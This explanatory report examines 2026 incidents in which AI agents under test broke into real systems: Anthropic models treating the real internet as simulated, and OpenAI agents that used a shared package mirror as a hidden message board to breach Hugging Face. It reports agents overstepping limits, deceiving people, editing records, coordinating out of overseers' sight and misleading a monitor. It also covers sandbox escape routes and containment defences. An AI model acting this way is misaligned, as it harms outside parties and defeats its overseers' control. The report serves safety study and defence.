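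Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with and without evidence that the internet was real. With the evidence, the model's output described the internet as real or possibly real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without it. But the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays either way.

Blunter wording worked better. When a tool's output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

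Reminders about scope also worked, but their effect weakened within a few turns. Researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. If the message came immediately before the action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. The effect may be a problem for any agent that works for hours.

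Anthropic also resampled the run in which the research model had stopped by itself. In replays from the moment the agent recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did when a fictional company name replaced the real one. Evidence that the company was real therefore affected whether the agent stopped, but the original outcome was partly luck.

An agent that is unlikely to stop at any one moment might still stop at some point in a long run. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But the chances may not be independent, since a model that has reasoned its way to continuing once may do so every time. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

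The research model was much more likely to stop when it had a formal way to do so. In one set of replays, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. When the replays began later, after the model had already reasoned about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit before it attacked anyone, so a working exit command would probably have prevented that incident.

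The edits and simulated replies in these experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The model also continues from a transcript that may contain its earlier misbehaviour, which could make further misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic used other models to classify most of the results, and it has more confidence in differences between versions of a transcript than in any single rate.

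### Why Anthropic changed its assessment

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated. They had stuck to their assigned tasks, and the most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic did say that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

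By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents also showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

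When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the tool outputs from its run one at a time, without the surrounding transcript, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for the research model, for the period when it was debating whether its surroundings were real, were 66% and 31%.

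Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the agent was told in its prompt that there was no internet, and the separate copies were not. But the prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't explain how the model's answers changed over time. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. The model had been dealing with real websites during this period.

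Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that operators wouldn't see its answer. It did so in 27% of answers that the question described as private notes, compared with 13% of ordinary answers. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1 or 2% without new evidence.

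Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool picked up a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own. The changing answers are better evidence of bias, though they don't show that the model was lying.

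The bias also misled a monitor. Anthropic had a second model review the transcript for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The second model flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

AISI found similar bias in its own incident, where Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the project's maintainer was a real person and counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. Mythos 5 used the most, and every invalid argument they found, from any model, supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers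 who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. AISI and Anthropic shared findings while they worked, so their studies are not fully independent.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, but METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. For now, nearly all the detailed evidence about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

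The September findings are consistent with the July explanation. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The error put real companies within the agents' reach, and the agents then handled the situation badly. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case because it described its target as real and attacked it anyway, so its behavior can be judged without inferring what it believed.

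Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single cause. Much of training takes place in simulations, where a model is correct to say its surroundings are fake, so models may lean towards that conclusion when unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it.

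Anthropic had also left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. At the time, weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake. It later trained another version of Mythos 5 with more of these exercises and tested both versions in simulations, where a model graded biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 4 for the released version and 2 for the version with more of the exercises.

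### Rebuilding the incidents as simulations

The four incidents each involved a different model and task, so they can't show which models are most prone to this behaviour. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran eight models through them. In these tests, a language model acting as an automated auditor creates the environment and tries to get the agent to misbehave.

The agent could solve the security exercise only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outside system. In another set of scenarios, the agent was given ordinary software and data work that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

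| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The security results are based on 150 runs. Anthropic emphasises the large improvement since Mythos 5, but this is partly a choice of comparison that makes the newer models look better, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful acts more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The ranking also depends on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in ordinary work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely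 to attempt an escape, although its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

These percentages are hard to interpret because in every harmful run the agent said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake, and there were no real people to hurt. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

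One model might do harm only when it has good reason to think nobody real is involved. Another might decide this because it wants to finish the task. Both would behave the same way in a simulation, but only the second would be dangerous on the real internet. The PyPI incident is separate evidence that Mythos 5 is the second type. There is no such incident for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

The transcripts of the original incidents can help here because their evidence came from real systems. Anthropic gave them to several models and recorded whether each would take the next harmful step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, it did not take that step in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. At the point where the research model began attacking neighbouring machines, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% of replays, but Opus 5 almost never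 did. These replays lasted one turn and began with another model's actions, so they are also an imperfect guide to what the newer models would have done themselves.

The auditor was looking for ways to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. It also wrote the messages from simulated people, and these sometimes read like a language model's writing, which gives a careful agent good reason to be suspicious. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face impossible tasks with unclear limits.

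In AISI's simulated challenges, the rate of attempts to deliver malicious code fell by a factor of about 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, whereas Anthropic's figures fell by a factor of about two and a half. Part of the difference is that the two tests counted different things. An agent that only faked an identity would count as severely harmful in Anthropic's test but not as an attempted delivery in AISI's.

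It is also unclear why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's experiment with extra training exercises supports the first explanation. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation, so the researchers can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Both could have contributed. An agent that holds back because it suspects a test may not hold back when it is doing real work.

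In AISI's challenges, the reasons Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 gave for not attacking were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, which suggests that it would attack more often if attacking were easier. Neither kind of explanation proves much alone, because Mythos 5's account of its own situation was so unreliable.

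Comparing models in the same simulation avoids some of these problems. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with easy steps to test willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Both versions faced the same simulation, so an unconvincing environment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the training could also have changed how readily the model dismissed its surroundings as fake.

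Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the agent says its environment is simulated. This will sometimes be unfair to an agent that would have behaved well with real people. But Mythos 5 said that the real internet was simulated too. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer in a test and explains that the ledger looked fake, the shop should still count the run as a failure, because the agent could also mistake the real ledger for a fake.

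## How containment works and where it fails

If an agent can mistake a real ledger for a fake, the shop can't rely on the agent's judgement to protect real money and needs safeguards outside the agent. Containment means all the measures that keep an agent's effects within scope, including the sandbox, network rules, permissions and live monitoring. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, when agents in a test environment with no direct internet access broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

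### Why an agent's sandbox has a harder job

Sandboxes are much older than agents. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code in a sandbox so that a malicious page can't read the visitor's files. *Application Isolation and Sandboxing*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of cyberattacks and defences, gives the goal as containing threats and minimising their impact. For ordinary software, the threats are mostly accidents, such as a program that fills up the disk, and malware that somebody wrote in advance. Malware usually does only what its author thought of, so it fails if the sandbox blocks that.

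A blocked agent can read the error message, work out what went wrong and try something else. It can keep trying for hours, and a tester may run thousands of copies at once. Even an agent that isn't hostile may do this. If the refund agent can't reach the payment service, it may look for another way to pay because its instructions tell it to resolve the complaint.

Agents also need more freedom than most untrusted programs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which announced a set of free tools in August 2025, points out that testers can't easily predict which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue goals of its own. Some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from files or the internet. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against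 models that might deliberately attack their sandboxes.

A list of forbidden commands is a common defence, but it works badly against an agent that can improvise. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes an experiment in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub and researchers checked which workarounds succeeded. Depending on the type of workaround, 69% to 98.6% of the lists proved fragile. A list of permitted actions fails more safely, because anything its author forgot stays blocked. Rashidi, who surveyed 39 papers, also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so testers have little evidence for choosing between them.

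### Tooling, host and network

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the agent has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the agent from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can reach. A set-up can be strict on one axis and lax on another. AISI's test in July, for example, had strict host isolation but gave the agents open internet access.

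The simplest precaution on the tooling axis is to leave out tools the task doesn't need. Testers also have to know where each tool runs. In AISI's software, the program that manages the evaluation stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. METR's evaluation platform works similarly. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the outer program holds the credentials for using the model, so an agent can't find them by searching its sandbox. But some AI companies offer tools, such as web search, that run on the companies' own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that a sandbox's network rules don't govern these tools, and advises testers to treat enabling one as granting network access.

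Containers are the usual way to protect the host machine from an agent. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it. Containers are fast and use few resources because they share the machine's kernel, but this is also their main weakness, since an agent that takes over the kernel controls everything running on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software separating the virtual machine from the real one. SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 container escape challenges, with each container placed inside a hardened virtual machine so that escapes do no harm. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported in March 2026 that advanced models often escaped through common configuration mistakes but that none solved the hardest challenges.

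The safest default for a network is to block everything except what is on an allowlist. But an allowlist controls only where data can go. An agent allowed to download from a package site may also be able to upload data to it. Some settings on METR's platform therefore limit agents mostly to reading, so they can copy code from GitHub but can't publish any there. Agents can still send some information out through read requests, because they choose what to request.

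Many agents need to install software packages from public sites such as PyPI. A package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of packages, lets them do this without contacting those sites directly. If an agent asks for a package the mirror doesn't have, the mirror downloads it. This requires an internet connection, so the agent can still reach a machine that is online.

Credentials such as passwords and access keys need limits too. A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours, so it is of little use to an agent that copies it for later. Limiting the credential to one run, and to the actions that run requires, is safer still. The refund agent's payment key, for example, could cover a single order and expire when the run ends. METR's platform can also keep a credential out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and a program called a proxy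 adds it before forwarding the request.

The best combination of these measures depends on what the agent could do if it misbehaved. Here is a reasonable combination for each of three agents.

| Agent | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering agent | Search over a fixed set of documents; no ability to run code | An ordinary container is enough | No access beyond the documents |
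| Refund agent | Customer lookup, payments and email; no ability to run code; the payment tool enforces a cap | An ordinary container that holds copies of the shop's systems | The copies, plus the courier's tracking page for reading only |
| Security agent | A shell, programming tools and attack software | A separate virtual machine for each run, on hardware with nothing else of value | The practice targets only, with any other software loaded in advance |

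The question-answering agent has hardly any means of escape, so a virtual machine would add expense and little safety. The refund agent can't run code either, but it could do harm with the tools it is supposed to have. A sandbox won't detect a payment to the wrong customer made through the proper payment tool. As METR puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." The shop should therefore build the cap into the payment tool, where the agent can't override it.

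A security agent needs the strictest host and network settings because it needs such a broad set of tools. Testing its hacking skills also means giving it the tools and instructions to use skills that could help it escape its sandbox. OpenAI's tests of such agents blocked direct internet access but let them install packages through a mirror.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI gave each run its own container, but many runs shared the same mirror. Trouble began during training, before the security tests. OpenAI's timeline dates the first stray file to 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open some online files that its task referred to. It tried and failed to reach them through the mirror, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the mirror asking whether anyone had a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding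 such notes and adding their own.

By 26 May, agents had used the mirror to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access around this time. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered.

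On 26 June, agents in a run of the security benchmark ExploitGym gained administrator access to the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

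The agents kept going for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed the mirror late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the mirror. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and built a replacement mirror, which also cleared the message board. It restarted its security tests on 7 July.

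Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. They ran mainly on an internal research model that, according to OpenAI, had been trained while agents had the old board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model kept this learned behaviour after the mirror was rebuilt and the old notes were erased.

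On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the mirror instead. The next day, another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the company's users and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board joined the attack. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts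 on four other services, including one as a relay and one to store data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity involving the mirror's accounts. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of connected machines. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day.

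The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas on the mirror that agents had used for messages.

The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came eight days after the first code appeared on a Hugging Face worker and nearly eight weeks after one of OpenAI's teams first noticed the message board.

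### What outsiders could check

Some independent evidence supports the account of how the attack unfolded, but the account of OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period that the investigation by Wijk and colleagues would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. Six were close to questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The scope left out the first signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

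In their six days on site, the investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators received unredacted transcripts, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They arrived at that figure partly by taking 100 random messages and looking for the actions that had produced them. This makes the counts of agents and messages fairly credible. But a small share of the activity was on channels missing from the data, and they had to rely on error-prone AI agents for most of the analysis.

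The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side of the response.

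### Where the isolation broke down

OpenAI's rule blocked direct internet access on 9 July, but it didn't cover indirect paths. The sandbox could contact the mirror, and the mirror could contact the internet. Each permission was reasonable alone, but together they gave the agents a way out. Testers therefore have to check what each permitted service can do on an agent's behalf. For example, a shop might remove its refund agent's email tool but forget that the ticket system emails customers whenever a ticket changes.

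The mirror also let runs affect one another. Wijk and colleagues explain that its software wasn't explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were downloading even before any of them tried to communicate. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. On average, one will escape, but if they share a message board, that agent's discovery could let all 1,000 out.

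Shared storage also let later agents use what earlier ones had found. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left on the mirror and used it to regain administrator access. Giving every agent a fresh sandbox didn't prevent this, nor did it in AISI's test, where agents left things for one another on GitHub.

OpenAI had many runs share one credential for the mirror so that agents could install packages. The agents needed only this access to leave notes on the original message board, so they didn't have to break any security measure. A shared credential also makes it harder to tell which run did what, and revoking it cuts off every run that depends on it.

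The alert of 27 June shows how hard it is to monitor this kind of test. Scanning other machines is suspicious on an ordinary office network, but in a security test it may be part of the agent's task. Telling the difference requires knowing which machines the agent is allowed to scan. The responders correctly identified the source as a test, but the agents had left the part of the network meant for the test.

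Information about the danger also failed to reach the people who needed it. A team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Testers may also assume that an environment is isolated without checking. Irregular's exercises for Anthropic had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, and a simple connection test would probably have found it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents used previously unknown flaws in the mirror to reach the internet. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed, but agents were on the internet again about 35 hours later, so those results had not shown that the mirror was secure.

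### The new safeguards and their costs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since added more layers. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster.

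These layers help most when they fail independently. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. But if one stolen administrator credential opens both, the second layer adds almost no protection. This is a realistic concern because the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

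Stronger isolation can slow a test down or rule it out. METR measured how quickly a sandbox with half a processor could start programs one after another. The sandbox started about 35 a second under one of METR's locked-down network settings, which records each program before letting it start, compared with about 410 under a more open setting. None of METR's hardened environments can use graphics processors, so a test that needs them has to run in an ordinary container. Some of the hardened environments also can't run older 32-bit programs, which could exclude some of the software a security agent might have to attack.

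Both companies now also block more outbound traffic by default. OpenAI removed the mirror from its research sandboxes. It also bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies cached web content for specific work. These restrictions make some tests less realistic, so their scores may understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

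Network controls can also distort what the agent sees. Attackers often scan a machine's ports, the numbered entry points for its network services, to see which are open. On one of METR's settings, every port looks open because the proxy accepts each connection before the connection reaches the target. A security agent would waste time on services that don't exist, or conclude that its surroundings were fake. METR advises testers to run such tasks on another setting.

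Checks before a run can catch simple mistakes. Anthropic wants testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also recommends letting the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. This should happen under close human supervision, in a sandbox that has no internet access and preferably sits inside a second one. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations, it found several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

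Such checks take staff time, and a small number of attempts may miss a rare escape. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true escape rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, an evaluation with 10,000 runs would have about 300 escapes. Anthropic therefore advises testing the sandbox at length. METR's platform has no automatic check of this kind yet, so METR tells testers in its documentation to inspect the settings themselves before a sensitive run.

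Since some flaws will get past these checks, both companies have also expanded live monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already monitored much of its training and internal coding work this way, but not the evaluations in the incident. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent interacts with them. These could be especially useful in security tests, where ordinary alerts are ambiguous.

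OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors' ability to spot this behaviour, so the monitors may do less well against a new kind of attack.

Monitoring takes computing power and can affect test results. If a monitor ends a legitimate run, the agent looks less capable than it is. If it correctly ends a run at the first sign of an escape, the tester doesn't learn how far the agent would have gone. A model monitored during training could also learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to reduce the incentive to avoid detection.

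An alert also has to lead to action. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would require them to have a reason for letting it continue. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every evaluation of a certain type, and a system that stops an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert.

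The 30 minutes start when the responders receive the alert, and OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. An agent could therefore have up to an hour after detection. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent more than two days on the internet before they ran code at Hugging Face. Faster agents might need an automatic stop. The rule will also interrupt some harmless tests, and a long run may be expensive to repeat.

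The wider response slowed OpenAI's research considerably. OpenAI said in its first statement that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly to strengthen security. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under practices it asks every organisation to adopt when testing such models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for using the model must stay outside the sandbox. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable and monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity while it runs.

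The prompt has to state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfigured network gives the agent access anyway, the instruction not to use it is still clear. A claim that the agent has no access would be false, and the agent might take it as evidence that the internet it has found is a simulation.

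If an evaluator needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. This seems sensible after the incidents of 2026, but it gives a developer more influence over how outsiders test its models. A small university group might also struggle to meet the requirements. AISI has published its sandboxing tools and a guide to building evaluation systems, which should reduce the work, but the group would still need people to respond to monitoring alerts.

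## Why a threat model of human misuse is not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic added most of these safeguards only after their agents had attacked other companies. Both had already put a lot of work into stopping people from using their models for harm, but that work did little during the tests because the testers had switched off the misuse safeguards and nobody involved was trying to cause harm.

A threat model describes who or what might harm which assets, and with what abilities and access. To build one for its refund agent, the shop would first list what it wants to protect, such as its money and its customers' records. It would then list who or what could harm them and work out what each could do. For instance, a thief with a stolen order number could ask for a refund but couldn't open the ledger. For each route to harm, the shop would choose a defence, test it, and decide whether to accept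 the remaining risk.

People don't build defences against sources of harm that their threat model leaves out. If the shop thinks only of dishonest customers, it may check identities carefully but never consider what the agent itself could do with the payment tool. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the danger of agents intentionally causing harm inside AI companies. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, gives the headings of that assessment as means, motive and opportunity.

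### A harmful person or an overreaching agent

In the misuse threat model, a person uses a released product to cause harm. For example, someone who wants to break into a hospital's network asks a chatbot to write the attack. The person supplies the intent and the target, and the AI model supplies the skill. The developer therefore puts misuse safeguards between the user and the AI model.

The other threat model covers an agent that acts beyond its scope, even if nobody involved wants any harm. A tester or customer gives the agent a legitimate task and some tools. The agent then uses those tools, or others it finds, in ways nobody authorised.

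| | Human misuse | Agent acting beyond its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A person using the model | The agent, while working for someone with a legitimate purpose |
| Intent | The person means to cause harm | Nobody need mean harm; the agent may only be trying to finish its task |
| Access | A public product, or a stolen copy of the model | The tools, credentials and networks that the agent receives, plus any it obtains |
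| Where the defences sit | Between the user and the model | Between the agent and everything it could affect |
| When harm can begin | After release or theft | In the first run with working tools, including during training |
| What would stop it | Refusals, classifiers and account bans | Isolation, narrow permissions, live monitoring, and an agent that stays within its scope |

Some cases only partly fit the misuse model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an exploit of Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent in which security testers extracted a user's sensitive information by planting instructions in an email. There was an attacker, but the user was the victim, so a classifier that looked only for malicious users would have monitored the victim instead of the attacker.

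AISI drew much the same distinction after its July incident. It warned that harm may come from capable agents in internal research, or in other settings with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A threat model hardly needs to include an agent that can barely operate a browser, but it might need to include a later model running in the same harness.

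### Fictional targets on a real network

If human misuse is the only threat considered, a security exercise against a made-up company looks safe because the target doesn't exist, the testers are trustworthy, and any attack the agent invents stays in the laboratory. Switching off the classifiers also seems to add no danger, since there is no criminal for them to stop.

The agent itself is also a possible threat in this exercise, because the testers have given it attack tools, told it to break into something, and removed filters that might have interrupted it. The fictional target defines only where the agent is supposed to go. Real people's safety depends on the network and the agent's own judgement, and a very hard task gives the agent a reason to look beyond that target.

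In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar discusses Anthropic's incidents and argues that a range full of fictional scenarios may seem low risk, but a model that strays out of it can't tell that it has done so. That is not always true, since Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In either case, McKerchar's advice holds that developers should assume an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until the containment has been shown to prevent it.

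Exercises run by Irregular, the testing company in Anthropic's incidents, also led to break-ins by models from Meta and Google. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August 2026. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes CNN's report, in which Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its Muse Spark model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who promised a full retrospective once the company had all the facts.

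Google's incident happened earlier but became public later. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' websites during an Irregular test in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model mistook the sites for targets within the scope of its test and stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, roughly two months or more after the break-ins. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google made sure the three companies knew but didn't think the incident required public disclosure.

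These cases are weak evidence about how often containment fails in general, because they all involve one testing company and one kind of mistake, a configuration error. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this error from the software flaw in the Hugging Face case. The cases are better evidence about how agents behave, because models from four developers, counting OpenAI's exercise with Irregular, attacked real systems when a test left the internet open. The behaviour therefore can't be a quirk of one company's training.

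Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not monitored these tests in real time. The misuse model may partly explain the lack of monitoring, because a company that expects trouble from its users has less reason to watch a test run by its own contractor.

### What it means for an agent to pursue goals beyond its sandbox

People sometimes say agents like these pursue goals beyond their sandbox. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a tester would respond differently to each.

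An agent may use unauthorised means even when its only aim is to complete its assigned task. For example, if the refund agent can't get the payment tool to work, it might find a manager's password in an old support ticket and use it to send the customer her $40.

An agent may also carry a habit from training into a new setting. If training rewarded it for every ticket it marked "resolved", whether or not the customer had been refunded, it might keep closing tickets early at a shop that wants refunds paid first.

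An agent may also have aims of its own, which it would pursue whatever task it was given. After paying for the kettle, such an agent might keep the manager's password because it would be useful for an aim the shop knows nothing about.

Most of the public evidence fits an agent that uses unauthorised means to complete its assigned task. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The agent in AISI's incident deceived people and edited the record of what it had done, but AISI concluded that it acted fundamentally to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product. Lying alone is therefore poor evidence of hidden aims, since an agent that needs a stranger to approve its code has an obvious reason to lie to that stranger.

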